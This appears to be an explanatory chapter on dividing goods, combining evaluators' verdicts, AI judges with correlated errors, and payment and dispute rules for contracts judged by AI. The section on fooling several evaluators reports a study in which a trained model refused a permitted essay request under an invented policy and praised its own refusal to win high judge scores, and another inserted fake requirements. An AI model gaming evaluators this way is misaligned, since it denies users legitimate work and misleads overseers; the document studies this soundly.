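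The Adjusted Winner procedure, proposed by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, replaces this bargaining with a calculation. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes it for two parties dividing several items. Each party distributes the same number of points, say 100, among the items. Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. If one party then has more points, it hands over items or parts of items until the totals are equal, starting with those the two valued most similarly.

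If both parties declare their points honestly, the result is Pareto optimal, their totals are equal, and neither party prefers the other's share. Aziz and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to maximising the lower of the two totals while splitting at most one item. Each party's valuation is still a weighted sum, so the guarantees fail if two items are worth more together than apart.

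They also hold only for the points that the parties declare. Suppose a client and a provider cancel a project and must divide a deposit and the future income from the code. The client values the deposit at 60 points and the income at 40, while the provider values the deposit at 40 and the income at 60. If both declare their values honestly, the client gets the deposit, the provider gets the income, and each has 60 points.

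Now suppose the client knows the provider's points and declares 41 for the deposit and 59 for the code. The client still wins the deposit by a point, but appears to have only 41 points to the provider's 60. To equalise the declared totals, the provider gives the client about 16 percent of the code income.

| Who misreports | Client's true points | Provider's true points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
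| Client only | 66 | 50 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, the provider tries the same trick and declares 59 for the deposit and 41 for the code. Each party then wins the item it values less. The declared totals are equal and the division is Pareto optimal under the declared values, but both parties would be better off if they swapped items.

An honest party always gets at least half of its own points, whatever the other declares, so a party that misreports gives up a guarantee of 50 points. Aziz and colleagues also examine equilibria, where neither party could gain by changing its declaration. If one party may choose how to break ties, equilibria always exist, are Pareto optimal by the parties' true values, and preserve at least three quarters of the combined value of the honest outcome. But this result assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants. A client and a provider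 who have stopped trusting each other are more likely to guess, and two wrong guesses can produce the outcome in the last row of the table.

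## How should the verdicts of several evaluators be combined?

A client with a panel of evaluators has to combine marks across criteria and across evaluators, and the result can depend on which comes first. Suppose three evaluators judge a website on payment and security, and the client requires it to pass on both.

| Evaluator | Payment | Security | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass | Pass | Accept |
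| Second | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| Third | Fail | Pass | Refuse |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

If the panel votes on each criterion, the site passes both by two votes to one, and the client must pay. If the panel instead votes on each evaluator's overall verdict, it refuses the site by two votes to one. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) call this the *doctrinal paradox* in *The One and the Many*. They were writing about appeal courts, where a defendant might be liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it.

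With more criteria, the two results can differ more. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The purchase must meet three conditions, and each employee thinks it fails a different one. Two of the three therefore accept each condition, but nobody supports the purchase. Similarly, a panel that votes on each criterion can accept a website that every member would reject.

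When every criterion is required, voting on each criterion is always at least as lenient as voting on overall verdicts. If a majority would accept a site overall, those same evaluators have passed it on every criterion, so a vote on each criterion accepts it too. A provider should therefore prefer voting on criteria.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee that a panel's answers are both complete and consistent if the rule works for any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all evaluators alike, and settles every question, including whether to accept, by the same voting standard.

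A panel can avoid the problem by giving up one of these demands. It can vote only on the criteria and deduce the verdict from the results, which is the natural choice when the parties have a rubric. It can let one evaluator decide. It can also assume that its members differ only in strictness, so that a stricter evaluator fails everything a more lenient one fails. The majority then always agrees with the middle evaluator, whose judgements are consistent.

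The last way to avoid contradictions is to leave some questions unanswered. If there are k questions, a panel will never contradict itself if it adopts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Five criteria and an overall verdict make six questions, so an answer needs the support of more than five sixths of the members. Each answer the panel adopts is then rejected by fewer than a sixth of the members, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Since that member's answers are consistent, the panel's are too.

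Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither order is always better, and that judges who face the paradox should vote on which to use. A client and a provider can choose the order before the work starts, though voting on criteria makes the contract easier to fulfil.

### Which order is more often right?

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two orders by how often each gives the correct answer. In their model, a university department decides whether a candidate deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each member judges each quality correctly with probability p, independently of the others. With three members, the majority is right about one quality with probability

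M = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.8, M is about 0.90. When members vote on each quality separately, they approve a deserving candidate with probability M², or 80 percent. If they vote on the overall verdict instead, each member approves such a candidate with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and a majority does so 70 percent of the time.

The advantage reverses for unworthy candidates, so the better order depends on how many candidates are worthy. The table applies the model to websites and three evaluators.

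| Each evaluator is right about a criterion | Sites that meet each criterion | Correct, voting on criteria | Correct, voting on verdicts | Correct, refusing every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 89% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 96% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on criteria is usually better, but that voting on verdicts does comparatively better when the panel is small, its members are unreliable, or few candidates are good enough. Voting on verdicts benefits more from lucky mistakes. For example, an evaluator who misses a security fault but wrongly fails the payment page still correctly refuses the site. But in the first row of the table, a client would do better to refuse every site without looking, so the advantage of voting on verdicts there is a poor reason to use it.

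A provider who has to repair a refused site needs to know the reasons for the refusal. If the panel must be right about the reasons as well as the verdict, voting on criteria is never worse than voting on verdicts. Whenever a majority of evaluators judges both criteria correctly, each criterion also has a correct majority, but each can have a correct majority without most evaluators being right about both. When p is 0.8, a panel that votes on criteria gets both right 80 percent of the time, while a panel that votes on verdicts has a majority that is right about both only 70 percent of the time.

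### Averages, majorities and unanimity

Now three evaluators judge the website from the earlier order, each with the same error rates as the single evaluator. Each passes a sound criterion 95 percent of the time and overlooks missing security 20 percent of the time. We assume for now that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Sound sites accepted | Sites without security accepted |
|---|---|---|
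| One evaluator, every criterion must pass | 77% | 16% |
| Majority on each criterion, every criterion must pass | 96% | 10% |
| Majority on the overall verdicts | 87% | 7% |
| All three must pass every criterion | 46% | 0.4% |
| Average of the three weighted totals, pass mark 80 | 98% | 65% |
| Majority on each criterion, then a weighted sum, pass mark 80 | 99% | 97% |

Taking the majority verdict on each criterion reduces both false acceptances and false rejections compared with using a single evaluator. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false acceptances, but it rejects more than half of the sound sites.

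The last row shows that more accurate verdicts can make a bad rule perform worse. A single evaluator using the weighted sum accepted insecure sites 83 percent of the time. It rejected the others mostly because it had wrongly failed them on something other than security, which pushed the total below 80. The majority vote removes most of those mistakes, so an insecure site reliably gets the 80 points it needs.

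Averaging pass-or-fail marks on a single criterion gives the share of evaluators who passed it. A minimum average of one half is then a majority vote, and a minimum of 1 requires unanimity. With graded scores, averaging lets one enthusiastic evaluator outvote two others. Scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.67 and clear a minimum of 0.6, although two of the three evaluators consider the work inadequate. The median is 0.5, which doesn't clear it. A provider who has fooled or bribed one evaluator can therefore gain more from an average than from a median.

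Unanimity avoids the doctrinal paradox, because all the evaluators accept a site overall exactly when all of them pass it on every criterion. Unanimity is also Pareto dominance with evaluators in place of criteria, so one site beats another if no evaluator rates it lower and at least one rates it higher. Evaluators need no weights, but a single dissenter can prevent a result, just as a lead on one minor criterion can when sites are compared by criteria.

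The panel will therefore often be unable to decide. If the three evaluators in the table must also be unanimous to refuse a site, they reach no verdict on 53 percent of sound sites and 41 percent of insecure ones. List and Pettit note that unanimity keeps a group's judgements consistent, but that most groups would get very little done under it. A contract that requires unanimity needs a rule for who wins when the panel splits.

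### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. The next table shows how often a panel overlooks missing security if each evaluator overlooks it 20 percent of the time and some of those oversights have a single cause that affects all the evaluators.

| Share of each evaluator's oversights with a common cause | Majority of three | Majority of nine | Unanimity of three |
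|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Half | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If evaluators make independent errors, going from three to nine prevents most of the remaining oversights. If half of the oversights are shared, the same increase prevents less than a quarter of those remaining. A unanimity rule loses even more of its protection when oversights are shared, because it works by giving each evaluator a chance to catch what the others missed.

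Language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

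k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of evaluators and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine evaluators and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such evaluators would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-evaluator panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate but independent evaluators would have been right 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if they were independent, so a client would be wrong to treat a unanimous verdict as near-certain proof.

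Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors. The most correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate voting schemes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, except for one that helped on some questions and hurt on others.

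The best single model matched the panel on the first set of questions and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three others. But a client can't identify the best model without knowing the correct answers, which weakens this as an argument against panels. On the first set, the average member was right 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel still did better than a model picked at random. People disagree about many of the questions, but even on those where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

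The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the mistakes that remain may be even more alike. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

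Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to evaluate the others. An evaluator will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so each evaluator overrated most of the models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The same could happen in a contract if an AI agency builds the website. The models that check the insecure code may miss the flaw because they make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

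### Answers that fool more than one evaluator

These studies measured mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. But training pushes a model toward outputs that its evaluator overrates, and other evaluators may overrate them too. AI developers met an early form of this problem around 2023, when they combined several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This reduced reward hacking but didn't end it, because the reward models shared some faults.

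In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied language models as evaluators. They took the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate them. Some of these smaller evaluators gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues then used each evaluator to train other models to answer users' requests.

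Models trained against the evaluators that didn't reason kept earning higher scores from those evaluators, but gpt-oss-120b eventually scored the models lower. Detailed rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent this. Training against the reasoning evaluators seemed to go much better, since the scores gpt-oss-120b gave also rose.

But when the researchers read the answers of one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found that it had learned a trick. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned what the user had asked for. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they checked. gpt-oss-120b still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions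 several times to warn of the trick.

The trick also worked on an evaluator that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the model beat the reference answers about 90 percent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. On the section with harder prompts, it scored 39 percent. Liu and colleagues trained a second model against an evaluator that compared answers in pairs. It scored 91 and 86 percent on the two sections, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. This model inserted requirements into its answers that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for the user's.

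A trick learned on one evaluator may therefore also work on an evaluator that the provider has never seen. But Liu and colleagues didn't test a panel, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the trick might have worked less well on a more varied group. Two other base models trained in the same way did not do as well on Arena-Hard. Still, a majority vote protects a client only if the trick fails on most of the panel. A person who read the essay request and the refusal would have noticed the trick at once.

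### Cheaper models, newer models and other evidence

Several recent tests bear on how to choose a panel's members. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which five models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion, with a strict majority deciding. The answer passes the task if the weighted sum of its criteria reaches a pass mark. Four AI systems attempted a set of mostly scientific and mathematical tasks, and a panel of five large models and a panel of five small ones judged the same answers. The small panel cost about a twentieth as much as the large one, or less.

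The two panels agreed on 84 percent of the criteria on average. The small models split three to two on 31 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for the large ones. One criterion required a particular step in a mathematical proof. All five large models marked the answer as failing, while two of the small ones passed it on the grounds that it contained the substance of the step.

Even so, both panels gave the same total on between 70 and 87 percent of tasks. Looram and colleagues suggest that this is partly because disagreements on different criteria cancel out in a sum, and partly because simple matching settled some criteria without a vote. A client who requires every criterion to be met can't rely on disagreements cancelling out. If two panels agree on each criterion 84 percent of the time, and agreement on one criterion is independent of agreement on the others, they will agree on all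 five criteria of a website only 42 percent of the time. The study had no human judgements for comparison, so it doesn't show which panel was right when they differed.

Verdicts can depend heavily on the choice of model. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test on 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Human jurors had already decided them through Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service. Each model received the same files and rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, decided 11 of the 99 cases differently from Opus 4.7, and 10 of those changes favoured the company.

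The changes came from a stricter view of the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused for years, and the company offered no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one also found the company's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. A contract that states the burden of proof precisely could remove some of this variation without a panel.

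The article, by three people from Kleros, proposes panels of several models to average out such leanings, but its figures suggest that a majority vote might not do so. Opus 4.8 ruled for the customer in 5 cases, 4 of which Opus 4.7 had decided the same way. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases, so a majority of the three models would have done so in 4 to 7 cases, depending on how ChatGPT's cases overlapped with the others'. That is at most half of Opus 4.7's total, although Opus 4.7 came closer to the jurors than ChatGPT did. A majority vote reduces the influence of a model that leans differently from the others, which helps only if the others' leaning is better.

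Adding a different kind of evidence may be worth more than adding another model. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared two ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The test's own scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one, while an AI evaluator read the conversation and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Across 2,160 conversations, the evaluator agreed with the test's own scoring only 56.2 percent of the time but gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 percent of the time, so running it again would have revealed very little of the disagreement.

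Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The AI evaluator passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on its instructions and how much of the conversation it was given. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model failed all 11, but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

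A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by checking whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The comparison favors the rule, because the test specified whether a change was required, which a company would often have to work out for itself. But the records show definitively whether the agent made a change, and an evaluator that reads only a polite conversation can easily get this wrong.

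If a program can check part of a deliverable, its result shouldn't be just one vote among several. Suppose two AI evaluators read the provider's report on a website, while a program tries to make a payment there. If each has one vote, the evaluators can outvote the program even when the payment fails. It is better to make the program's result a hard threshold and leave the evaluators to judge what a program can't.

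### Five confidence values and two payments

A small gap in the procedure can decide who gets the money, even with the right members and a fixed voting rule. A commenter on the *RFC* found such a gap in the first draft of its scheme, in which three AI judges each assess every requirement five times. Each run returns a pass or a fail and the model's own confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The majority of the five runs decides each judge's vote, and the majority of the three judges decides the requirement. If the confidence is below 0.7, a default rule favouring the client applies instead.

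The commenter supposed that the judges agree that the website meets R2 to R5, and return these results for R1:

| Judge | Five verdicts | Confidence in each |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pass, pass, pass, fail, fail | 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| Second | Five passes | 0.99 each time |
| Third | Five fails | 0.99 each time |

By majority, the first two judges pass R1 and the third fails it, so the first judge's vote is decisive. The draft doesn't say how to turn that judge's five confidence values into one number to compare with 0.7. Their mean is

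(2 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.69) / 5 = 0.81.

This clears the minimum, so the vote counts. R1 passes, the site scores 100, and the provider gets paid. With the median instead, the result is 0.69, which falls just short. The default rule then counts R1 as failed, and the site loses 25 points. Its total of 75 is below the pass mark of 80, so the client gets a refund.

Two programs could both follow the draft exactly and pay different parties on the same evidence, because the draft leaves open whether to use the mean or the median. The models' randomness doesn't cause the difference, since both calculations use the same verdicts and confidence values. Both calculations also count the first judge's confidence in two failing verdicts as if it supported a pass. If only the three passing runs are counted, the mean is 0.89 and the median 0.99, so the provider gets paid either way.

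Defining the calculation would close the gap, but it wouldn't make the confidence values informative. Another commenter had seen a model report a confidence of 0.9 in verdicts that it reversed on the next run. The next draft therefore records the confidence values but doesn't use them. It also limits how many of a judge's runs may differ from its majority verdict and requires all the judges to agree. In the example, the second and third judges disagree, so every program that follows the new draft will report the requirement as unresolved.

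A third commenter asked who ensures that the five runs are the right five. If a judge would pass a bad site in one run out of five, the chance of at least three passes in five honest runs is about 6 percent. Someone who secretly makes twenty runs has a 79 percent chance of getting at least three passes, and can then submit a favourable five in which every result is genuine. One proposed remedy is to number each run before anyone sees a result, and to allow a repeat only for technical failures that the contract lists in advance. This works only if whoever runs the model can't repeat a numbered run in private and keep the result they prefer.

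## What changes when the verdict decides who gets paid?

Once the verdict decides who gets paid, the client, who until now has mostly wanted a correct verdict, can profit from a wrong one. The provider still looks for the cheapest site that will pass, and the client may now look for a defect that excuses payment, especially if its budget has shrunk or another provider has offered a similar site for less.

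Adding prices to the website order shows how strong each temptation is. Suppose the client has agreed to pay £3,300, an hour of work costs the provider £60, and a complete site is worth £5,000 to the client. Meeting all five requirements takes 36 hours, or £2,160, so the provider makes £1,140 and the client gains £1,700. Skipping security saves the provider £720 but leaves the client with a site worth only £3,000. Another agency would charge £1,000 to add the missing security.

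### Full payment, a refund or a lower price

The table shows what each side ends up with if the provider skips security and the evaluator notices.

| What the client pays | Provider's profit | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, because the site scores 80 | £1,860 | −£300 |
| 20 percent less, to match security's weight | £1,200 | £360 |
| £1,000 less, the cost of adding security | £860 | £1,700 |
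| £2,000 less, the client's loss | −£140 | £1,700 |
| Nothing, and the client gives up the site | −£1,440 | £0 |
| Nothing, and the client keeps the site | −£1,440 | £3,000 |

The provider earns £1,140 from a complete site, but more by skipping security in the first two rows. Reducing the price in line with the weights doesn't prevent this, because security's 20 points are worth £660, less than the £720 the provider saves. With any of the larger reductions, the provider no longer gains by skipping security.

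A full refund deters the provider most, but it also gives the client the strongest incentive to refuse payment. A client who can refuse payment and keep a copy of the site gains £3,000 if the site is insecure and £5,000 if it is complete. Even the £3,000 is more than the client would gain by paying for a complete site. A client who must give the site up can still use the threat of refusal to bargain, because nobody else wants a site built for this client's business. The provider has already spent its £2,160 and would rather accept a steep discount than get nothing.

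Evaluator errors also do more harm when failing one criterion forfeits the whole payment. If every criterion must pass and the evaluator wrongly fails each one 5 percent of the time, a provider who delivers complete sites goes unpaid for 23 percent of them, and its average profit per site falls from £1,140 to £393. If each failed criterion instead costs its share of the price, the same errors cost the provider £165 per site on average.

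A reduction has to be large enough to allow for these errors. Suppose the evaluator notices missing security with probability d and wrongly fails good security with probability f. Doing the work then lowers the chance of a deduction by d − f, so the provider will do it only if

deduction > saving / (d − f).

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the deduction must exceed £960. Deducting the £1,000 that another agency would charge is just enough, and it costs an honest provider £50 on average.

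Partial payment has its own drawbacks. It makes small complaints worth pursuing, since each may win some money. Somebody must also decide how much to deduct for each fault, and the client has a reason to exaggerate its loss. If a deduction is too small, the provider can treat it as the price of leaving the work out.

### What contract law does about defects

American contract law uses both approaches. Under section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that nearly every state has adopted, a buyer may reject goods that fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract. Lawyers call this the *perfect tender* rule, which is close to a conjunctive rule. The buyer doesn't have to argue about how much a defect matters. Rejection also tends to waste little, because the seller can usually sell the goods to someone else.

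The rule invites buyers to reject goods for other reasons, such as a fall in the market price. In *Neumiller Farms v. Cornett* (1979), a broker had agreed to buy potatoes for making crisps at $4.25 per hundred pounds. After the market price fell to about $2, the broker began rejecting loads as unsuitable. The Alabama Supreme Court sided with the growers, because a buyer's dissatisfaction has to be genuine.

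The Code softens the rule in several ways. The most important is the seller's right to *cure*, or to replace or repair a defective delivery. The seller may do this until the delivery date, and sometimes for a reasonable time afterwards if it had good grounds to think the buyer would accept the goods. A buyer may lose the right to rely on a defect it didn't name if it could have found the defect and the seller could have cured it. After accepting the goods, a buyer can generally return them only for a defect that substantially reduces their value to that buyer.

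A right to cure greatly weakens the client's threat in the website order. Suppose the only fault is in the visual style, and fixing it takes two hours and costs £120. Without a right to cure, the client can demand a discount of almost the whole £3,300. If the provider has that right, it will never concede more than £120, because it can make the repair instead.

But a provider can use cure to get free testing. It could hand over the site without security and add security only if the evaluator notices that it's missing. If the evaluator misses the fault one time in five, this saves the provider £144 on average. Charging about £200 for each failed inspection would remove the gain and cost little to a provider who usually passes.

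For building work, courts apply the more lenient doctrine of *substantial performance*. The best-known case is *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent* (1921), about a country house in New York that cost more than $77,000. The contract required pipe made by the Reading company, but a subcontractor had used other makers' pipe in much of the house, apparently by oversight. The owner refused to pay the last $3,483. Replacing the pipe would have meant demolishing parts of the finished house, and the builder offered evidence that the other pipe was just as good.

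The state's highest court ruled for the builder by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the owner could deduct the difference in value, which was nominal or nothing, instead of the cost of replacement. A builder can't take back a house, so excusing the owner from paying because of a trivial defect would give the owner valuable work for free. Cardozo denied this leniency to builders who depart from a contract on purpose, and noted that parties can make any term a condition of payment if they say so clearly.

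The dissenting judges thought the owner had a right to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons. Their objection points to the doctrine's weakness, which is that a provider may quietly substitute something cheaper where the client can't prove a loss in value. It is also hard to show that a substitution was deliberate.

A custom website could fall under either body of law, since American courts usually ask whether a mixed contract is mainly for goods or for services. Economically it resembles the house, because it has little value to anyone else. A site with slightly wrong colours would probably count as substantial performance, but an online shop that leaks card numbers probably would not. The doctrine thus works like a hard threshold for serious faults, with a price reduction for minor ones. The reduction compensates the client with money it can spend on repairs, whereas under a weighted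 sum the compensation for a fault could be a prettier site.

### One evaluator's decision

Developers are now writing payment rules for AI agents that buy and sell work. Their documents are drafts and forum posts that report few results. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. The client pays the price into escrow, where software holds it until the job ends. The provider submits a reference to the finished work. A single evaluator, named when the client creates the job, then accepts the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client in full.

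This is harsher than perfect tender. The decision is final, the evaluator doesn't have to give a reason, and the provider has no formal opportunity to submit a corrected version. The standard also doesn't specify how the evaluator decides. The evaluator could be a program that applies a conjunctive rule or a weighted sum, or it could be the client.

A client who is also the evaluator can reject good work, or do nothing and get a refund when the deadline passes, even though the provider has delivered. An outside evaluator may have the opposite bias. In Crapis and colleagues' reference code, the evaluator's fee comes out of the provider's payment, so an evaluator who charges a fee earns it only by accepting. A flat fee for either verdict would remove that bias. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and they suggest relying on reputation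 or a forfeitable deposit for valuable jobs.

*Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a forum post by someone who had run a job market for AI agents for a few months, supports this concern. It describes the payment contract as a weekend's work and the evaluator as "the whole problem". The operator ended up with three kinds of evaluator: fixed rules, an AI coordinator, and a fallback in which several parties sign off. The post says that checking providers' reputations before they could take a job markedly improved the work, but gives no figures.

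In the draft *ADRP*, Stone (2026) proposes more ways to settle a dispute. An arbitrator could divide the money, for example 30 percent to the buyer and 70 percent to the seller. A buyer could also complain that the work meets every agreed requirement but is unfit for their purpose, which a rubric alone can't settle. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would select the arbitrators.

Silence has opposite effects in the two drafts, and each effect gives one side a reason to delay. In Stone's, a buyer who doesn't complain in time is treated as having approved the work, while in ERC-8183 an evaluator who says nothing triggers a refund.

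Stone also charges a fee for filing a dispute, usually 10 percent of the price, and returns it if the complaint succeeds. A client with a baseless claim to a full refund therefore gains on average by filing if the chance of winning by mistake is above about 9 percent. Under a conjunctive rule with five criteria, each wrongly failed 5 percent of the time, that chance is 23 percent, and the fee would have to be about 29 percent of the price to deter the claim. The fee is capped at $1,000, so on a $50,000 job even a 2 percent chance of a mistaken refund makes filing worthwhile.

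### When the judges disagree

The *RFC* has the client and provider sign a *procedure manifest* before work starts, which sets out how the evaluator should decide. It covers the rubric, the AI judges and their instructions, the evidence they may see, and how the software will combine their verdicts. It also specifies what happens to the money and which side wins if the answer remains unclear. Both sides can run the judges themselves before deciding whether to start a dispute.

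Such trial runs help least in disputes, where the parties need them most. The practitioner who saw verdicts change on about 4 percent of reruns found most of the changes in borderline cases. If 40 of 1,000 verdicts are unstable, and all 40 are among the 50 that lead to a dispute, the judge is unreliable in 80 percent of disputes, although it looks 96 percent reliable overall. Another commenter explained that a model can give different answers even with its randomness setting at zero, because the server groups requests differently when it is busy, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

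Under the first draft's confidence rule, the same verdicts could lead to either side being paid, so in September 2026 the author proposed the stricter version, which requires a unanimous panel. If the judges disagree about a requirement, the side with the burden of proof loses on that requirement. The proposal was still awaiting review when the author posted it.

The revision records "unresolved" separately from pass and fail. As one commenter argued, a refund after an unclear result doesn't show that the client was right. The distinction matters if other agents later use the record to judge the provider's reputation.

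The author calls the burden of proof one of the two most consequential terms in the new draft and advises parties to negotiate it as carefully as the price. A calculation for the website order supports this, assuming three judges who err independently and at the same rates as the earlier panel.

| Rule | Who bears the burden | Sound sites paid for | Sites without security paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
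| Every requirement must pass | Provider | 46% | 0.4% |
| Every requirement must pass | Client | 99.9% | 49% |
| Weighted sum, pass mark 80 | Provider | 69% | 54% |
| Weighted sum, pass mark 80 | Client | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Under the conjunctive rule, moving the burden from the provider to the client more than doubles a sound site's chance of payment. It also lets through about half of the insecure sites, but this may not tempt the provider to skip security. At the earlier prices, doing so would earn an average of £170, against nearly £1,140 for a complete site. Under the weighted sum, the provider does better to skip security whoever bears the burden. The author's list of changes doesn't mention the weighted total, so the revision may have left the first draft's main weakness in place.

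Requiring unanimity also makes it easier for whichever side benefits from an unresolved result to manipulate the judges. Suppose the provider has the burden of proof, and misleading evidence gives the client a 10 percent chance of convincing any given judge that any given requirement wasn't met. With three judges and five requirements, the client has a 79 percent chance of leaving at least one requirement unresolved. If a majority decided each requirement, the client would succeed 13 percent of the time.

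It therefore makes sense to place the burden of proof for each requirement on the side that can more easily produce the relevant evidence. For example, the provider can show the results of a security test more easily than the client can prove a hidden flaw, while the client is better placed to prove that it sent the page content on time. A contract could also split the money at stake on an unresolved requirement, which would reduce what either side gains from confusing a judge.

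The author claims only that a manifest that follows the specification shows the parties agreed on a complete procedure in advance. The parties may still have agreed on a bad rubric.

### Published criteria and hidden tests

One objection to the scheme, mentioned in the first section, is that a published rubric becomes a target. Letting the provider run the judges in private makes this worse. Suppose each way of disguising an insecure site has a 20 percent chance of fooling a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same site. A provider who tries ten disguises has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and that disguise will also work in the official run. A less consistent judge would make these private runs less useful for gaming, but would also make the result harder for honest providers to predict.

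The commenter who raised the objection accepted that the parties to an acceptance test are supposed to know what is in it. The suggested remedy was to look for ways to game the rubric before signing it. A client could ask an AI agent to design the worst site that would still pass, then revise the criteria to rule that site out.

Hiding the criteria would make them harder to game, as the Kenyan phone experiment suggests. But a provider can't agree to a requirement it hasn't seen, or work out what to charge for it. If the client can announce after delivery that the site also had to work in Welsh, the client can always find a reason not to pay.

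A compromise is to publish each criterion but hide its test. The contract might say that an outside tester must be unable to read stored card numbers, but not list the attacks the tester will try. The tester should choose the attacks before the work begins, since otherwise the client could press for ones it knows the finished site will fail. To prove that nobody changed the attacks later, the tester can give both sides a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that describes them. Any change to the file would produce a different code.

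The provider should see the file after the verdict so it can check the result and repair the fault. The file is then no longer secret, so a second inspection may need new attacks.

The client can also publish 20 tests and run five of them, chosen at random after delivery. A provider who fails one test has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, so the deduction must be more than four times the saving. For security that means over £2,880, well above the client's £2,000 loss, and courts may refuse to enforce a deduction that looks like a punishment. Random checks therefore suit requirements that the provider would save little by skipping.

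### Arbitration with AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration, uses AI more cautiously. In November 2025, it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. They check the AI's summary of their claims, and the AI then applies the law and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator revises the draft, which the parties never see, and issues the award.

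The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the AI arbitrator suits complex or subjective cases. It describes a system that applies legal reasoning to documents, with no weights or pass mark. In an American building dispute, that would often mean applying the doctrine of substantial performance. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA's guidance for arbitrators who use AI requires independent human judgement, checks against trusted sources and disclosure to the parties.

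Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA's claims of 20 to 25 percent faster decisions and at least 35 percent lower costs come from early testing.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator's. The party could use it to recognize a weak case and settle early, or to test different versions of its argument. The human arbitrator's review makes a rehearsed argument less certain to succeed than before an AI panel that decides alone.

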